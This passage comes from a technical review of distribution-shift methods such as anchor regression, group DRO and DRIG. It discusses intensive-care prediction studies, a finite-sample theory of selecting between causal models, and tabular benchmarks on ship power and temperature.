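A third possibility is to set $\gamma$ from prior knowledge about the size of future shifts, but this is difficult because $\gamma$ interacts with ordinary regularisation. The linear models also had a ridge, lasso or elastic-net penalty with weight $\lambda$. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ by a factor of 10, the best $\gamma$ fell by a factor of about 10, so the product $\lambda\gamma$ stayed roughly constant. They know of no earlier work that describes or explains this.

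The identity for ridge regression given earlier may partly explain this. A ridge penalty protects against independent measurement errors in the covariates, so anchor regression with a ridge penalty minimises the worst case over shifts and measurement errors together. A stronger ridge penalty also makes the model rely less on its covariates, which could reduce the need for a large $\gamma$. But this does not explain why the product should stay constant. The number and depth of the trees in anchor boosting had no clear effect of this kind.

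### Anchors that violate the assumptions

Londschien and colleagues also tried three alternatives to the database label as the anchor when predicting lactate (a marker of poor circulation) four hours ahead. The first combined the database label with the type of admission, the insurance, the hospital ward and the year. The second was the patient identifier, which had about 300,000 different values in the core training data. The third was the set of diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay.

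Diagnosis codes are not exogenous anchors, because a patient's condition during the stay determines them, so Theorem 1 does not hold when they are used. Even so, linear regression with any of the four anchors could improve predictions on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Boosting behaved similarly, with more random variation.

Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions. The gains may also have a simpler explanation. With diagnosis codes as the anchor, the penalty favours a model whose errors average to zero within each diagnosis. If a new hospital has a different mix of diagnoses but similar patients within each, the model's average error there is still zero. This mechanism does not require an exogenous anchor, but it concerns only the average error and does not bound the worst case. If very different anchors produce similar gains, the gains alone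 are weak evidence that hospitals differ in the way the theorem assumes.

### When some local patients are available

In practice, a hospital may be able to collect outcomes for some of its own patients. Londschien and colleagues used these to adjust a linear model trained elsewhere:

$$\hat b=\arg\min_b\ \sum_{i\in\text{target}}(y_i-x_i^\top b)^2+\alpha\,\|b-\hat b_{\text{source}}\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the coefficients close to those of the external anchor regression. With one covariate, the solution is a weighted average of the local and external slopes, with weights $\sum_i x_i^2$ and $\alpha$, so the local slope gets more weight as the number of local patients grows. For boosted trees, the researchers kept the splits and replaced each leaf value with a weighted average of the old value and one fitted to local data.

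Cross-validation on the local patients selected $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together. A small local sample therefore also helps to choose $\gamma$, which the external data could not determine.

Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- With very few local patients, the unadjusted external model does best, because the local sample is too small even to choose the settings.
- With more, the adjusted external model does best.
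- With many, a model trained only on local data does best, and the external data add nothing.

For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the task. They stopped helping once around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. SICdb was about as dissimilar as NWICU. On PICdb, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting creatinine or lactate, so a children's hospital would soon do better with its own records.

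Londschien and colleagues compare their results with those of a large neural network that Burger and colleagues trained on the same kind of data in 2025. Without local training, that network performed about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients, so scale alone gives a benefit of similar size. Burger and colleagues also found that quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

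### How many labelled examples a choice between models needs

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem in theory. The learner has several candidate linear models, each fitted to a large source dataset using a different subset of the covariates, and $n$ labelled examples from the target. Partial knowledge of the causal structure determines which subsets are worth considering. The learner aims to do as well as the best candidate without doing worse than a model trained on the target examples alone.

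Their procedure has two steps. It discards candidates that differ too much from the target-only model, and if none remain, it returns the target-only model. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates, removes those that are far from the combination, and repeats this until nothing changes. With unlimited source data and $d$ covariates, the excess risk over the best linear predictor for the target is, with high probability, at most

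$$\min\Big\{C\,\frac dn,\ \ \varepsilon^*+\Delta_{\max}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the usual rate for a regression on the target data. In the second, $\varepsilon^*$ is the excess risk of the best candidate. The *margin* of another candidate is its target risk minus that of the best one, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest margin that the target sample is too small to detect. If the best candidate is good and all margins are large, $\Delta_{\max}$ is zero. The result also requires on the order of $d\log d$ target examples, somewhat more than the number of covariates.

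Distinguishing two candidates with margin $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta$ target examples. Kostin and colleagues prove that with fewer than a constant multiple of $1/\Delta$ examples, every algorithm has an excess risk of at least $\Delta/8$ for some pair of source and target, with a probability that does not shrink towards zero. Knowing that one of the candidates is invariant does not help if there are too few data to show which one predicts well.

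Their example has two causes of the outcome, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+U_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+U_3,\qquad X_4=Y+U_4.$$

All noise terms and both causes have variance 1. In the target, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each receive an additional shift of size $t$, and the mechanism of $X_4$ stays the same. The table gives the target risk of models trained on the source.

| Covariates used | Risk | $t=0$ | $t=1.5$ | $t=3$ | $t=6$ |
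|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $\tfrac13+\tfrac{t^2}{9}$ | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Both causes and $X_4$ | $\tfrac12$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_1$ only | $2+t^2$ | 2.00 | 4.25 | 11.00 | 38.00 |

The margin between the first two models is 0.08 at $t=1.5$ and 0.83 at $t=3$, so the smaller shift requires about ten times as many target examples. Large shifts are easier to handle because it takes fewer examples to identify an unsuitable model.

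When two training environments differ only in $X_1$, IRM, V-REx, group DRO and anchor regression all return the model with all four covariates. Anchor regression does so because that model has a mean residual of zero in both environments. Invariant causal prediction keeps only $X_1$ and does worst. In simulations with four target examples, the procedure of Kostin and colleagues did worse at intermediate shifts than the model with both causes and $X_4$, especially when it had many candidates. With eight examples, the gap was much smaller.

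This analysis helps to explain the three regimes in intensive care, although the methods differ. A very small local sample is not enough to identify a suitable external model, and if the sample is very large, $Cd/n$ is small enough for local data to suffice. Causal knowledge is most useful at intermediate sample sizes, provided that the shift is large.

Kostin and colleagues also tested their procedure on the activity of ten genes in human cells. Invariant causal prediction did not accept any subset of the covariates as invariant, probably because many unobserved genes influence the ones in the data, so they had to consider all 512 subsets of the nine covariates.

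### Ships and weather

Kostin and colleagues write that, on realistic benchmarks, ordinary ERM often outperforms methods that search for invariant predictors. Their evidence includes *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). One reason they give is that the invariant covariates often cannot be identified from the training environments. The other is that, even when they can be, they may predict weakly in the new environment. In the example above, the model that uses both causes illustrates this second reason. Its risk never changes, but at small shifts it is up to three times that of the model with all four covariates.

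*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared ERM with nine other methods on three tabular datasets. Two concern the power consumption of cargo ships, one simulated and one from real sensors. Their test data have new wind speeds and come from a later period. The third dataset is for predicting air temperature in new climates and at later dates. The hyperparameter search followed DomainBed's procedure. The table shows the mean absolute error on the shifted test data.

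| Method | Ships, simulated (kW) | Ships, real (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 ± 16 | 1,576 ± 133 | 1.741 ± 0.008 |
| Group DRO | 934 ± 15 | 1,784 ± 63 | 1.734 ± 0.016 |
| IRM | 934 ± 20 | 1,782 ± 168 | 1.737 ± 0.016 |
| V-REx | 1,094 ± 99 | 1,628 ± 49 | 1.739 ± 0.003 |
| Quantile risk | 950 ± 12 | 1,627 ± 149 | 1.761 ± 0.003 |

ERM's error was 6.6%, 58.3% and 28.6% higher on the shifted data than on unshifted test data, so there was room for improvement, but none of the ten methods consistently did better. IRM with an information bottleneck had the lowest error on real ships, 1,531 kW, but the highest on simulated ones, 1,136 kW.

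The choice of settings was again a weak point. Kolesnikov selected models on shifted validation data, which should have favoured robust models. On the real ships, however, the validation shift did not closely resemble the test shift, as ERM's error was 628 kW on the validation data and 1,576 kW on the test data.

These results do not show which kind of shift caused the errors. TableShift notes that covariate, concept and label shift are hard to tell apart in a finite sample. The errors in the table are averages over all the shifted data, so a method could have lowered the error in the worst climate without visibly improving these averages. Anchor regression was not among the ten methods.

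### Anchor regression and group DRO on the same data

There appear to be few direct comparisons of anchor regression with group DRO on real data. Shen and colleagues provide two in their tests of DRIG, the method that also uses differences in variance.

Their first dataset contains the activity of ten genes in single human cells, with one gene as the outcome and the other nine as covariates. The training data consist of 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, in each of which an experiment had altered the activity of one of the ten genes. In the test environments, the experiment had altered an unobserved gene instead. The researchers chose the 50 test environments, out of several hundred, on which OLS fitted to untreated cells did worst.

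The gene-expression study compared DRIG with anchor regression, group DRO, OLS on untreated cells and OLS on the pooled data. As $\gamma$ grew, the highest error over the 50 environments fell for both DRIG and anchor regression, but DRIG's was lower. Group DRO did worse than DRIG and anchor regression when those two used a penalty. The ranking suggests that the experiments changed the variability of gene activity as well as its average, since DRIG can use changes in variability and anchor regression cannot. The results hardly changed once $\gamma$ exceeded about 5, so its exact value mattered less than in the intensive-care data, though it could still matter for particular test environments.

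Choosing the environments on which OLS failed puts OLS at a disadvantage, but it does not obviously favour any of the three robust methods over the others. In the earlier experiment with unseen knockdowns, by contrast, anchor regression and DRIG did worse than OLS, but each training set there contained only one kind of knockdown. Here the ten training environments cover ten different genes, and this greater variety may be why the penalties helped.

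Shen and colleagues also tested two extensions of DRIG that use some labelled cells from the test environments. One uses these cells to set $\gamma$ and the weights of the training environments, and the other can also change the shape of the protected set. Both outperformed all methods that used only training data. The more flexible one also did better than OLS fitted to the labelled test cells, but its advantage shrank as the number of these cells grew, much as external data lost their value in the intensive care study.

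The second dataset comes from intensive care. The task was to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission from 31 covariates. The training environments were four American regions in eICU, with 784 patients in total, and the test environment was MIMIC-III, with 67 patients. Although the data violate DRIG's assumption of a least disturbed reference environment, DRIG had a lower error than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled OLS.

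There is only one test environment, so the worst-environment error is the error in that environment, and 67 patients give only a rough estimate of it. The choice of training environments may also have limited how much the anchor penalty could help. Earlier studies of regional transfer found that eICU regions resemble one another, so their mean residuals may have contained little information about how a Boston hospital would differ.

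Researchers also ran both anchor regression and group DRO on a third dataset, from the optical experiment of Saengkyongam and colleagues described earlier. Of the three, only the gene experiment compares the two methods by their highest error over many new environments, and anchor regression did better there. Shen and colleagues present these errors in plots, which show the ranking more clearly than the size of the difference.

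The two large intensive care studies do not show how anchor methods compare with group DRO or V-REx, although both use AUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Rockenschaub and colleagues used neural networks to predict kidney injury of any stage within six hours and evaluated them by AUROC. Londschien and colleagues used linear models and trees to predict only the most severe stage within 48 hours and evaluated them by the precision–recall curve. Londschien and colleagues compared the anchor methods with the same models at $\gamma=1$ and with models trained on local data, but not with either group DRO or V-REx.
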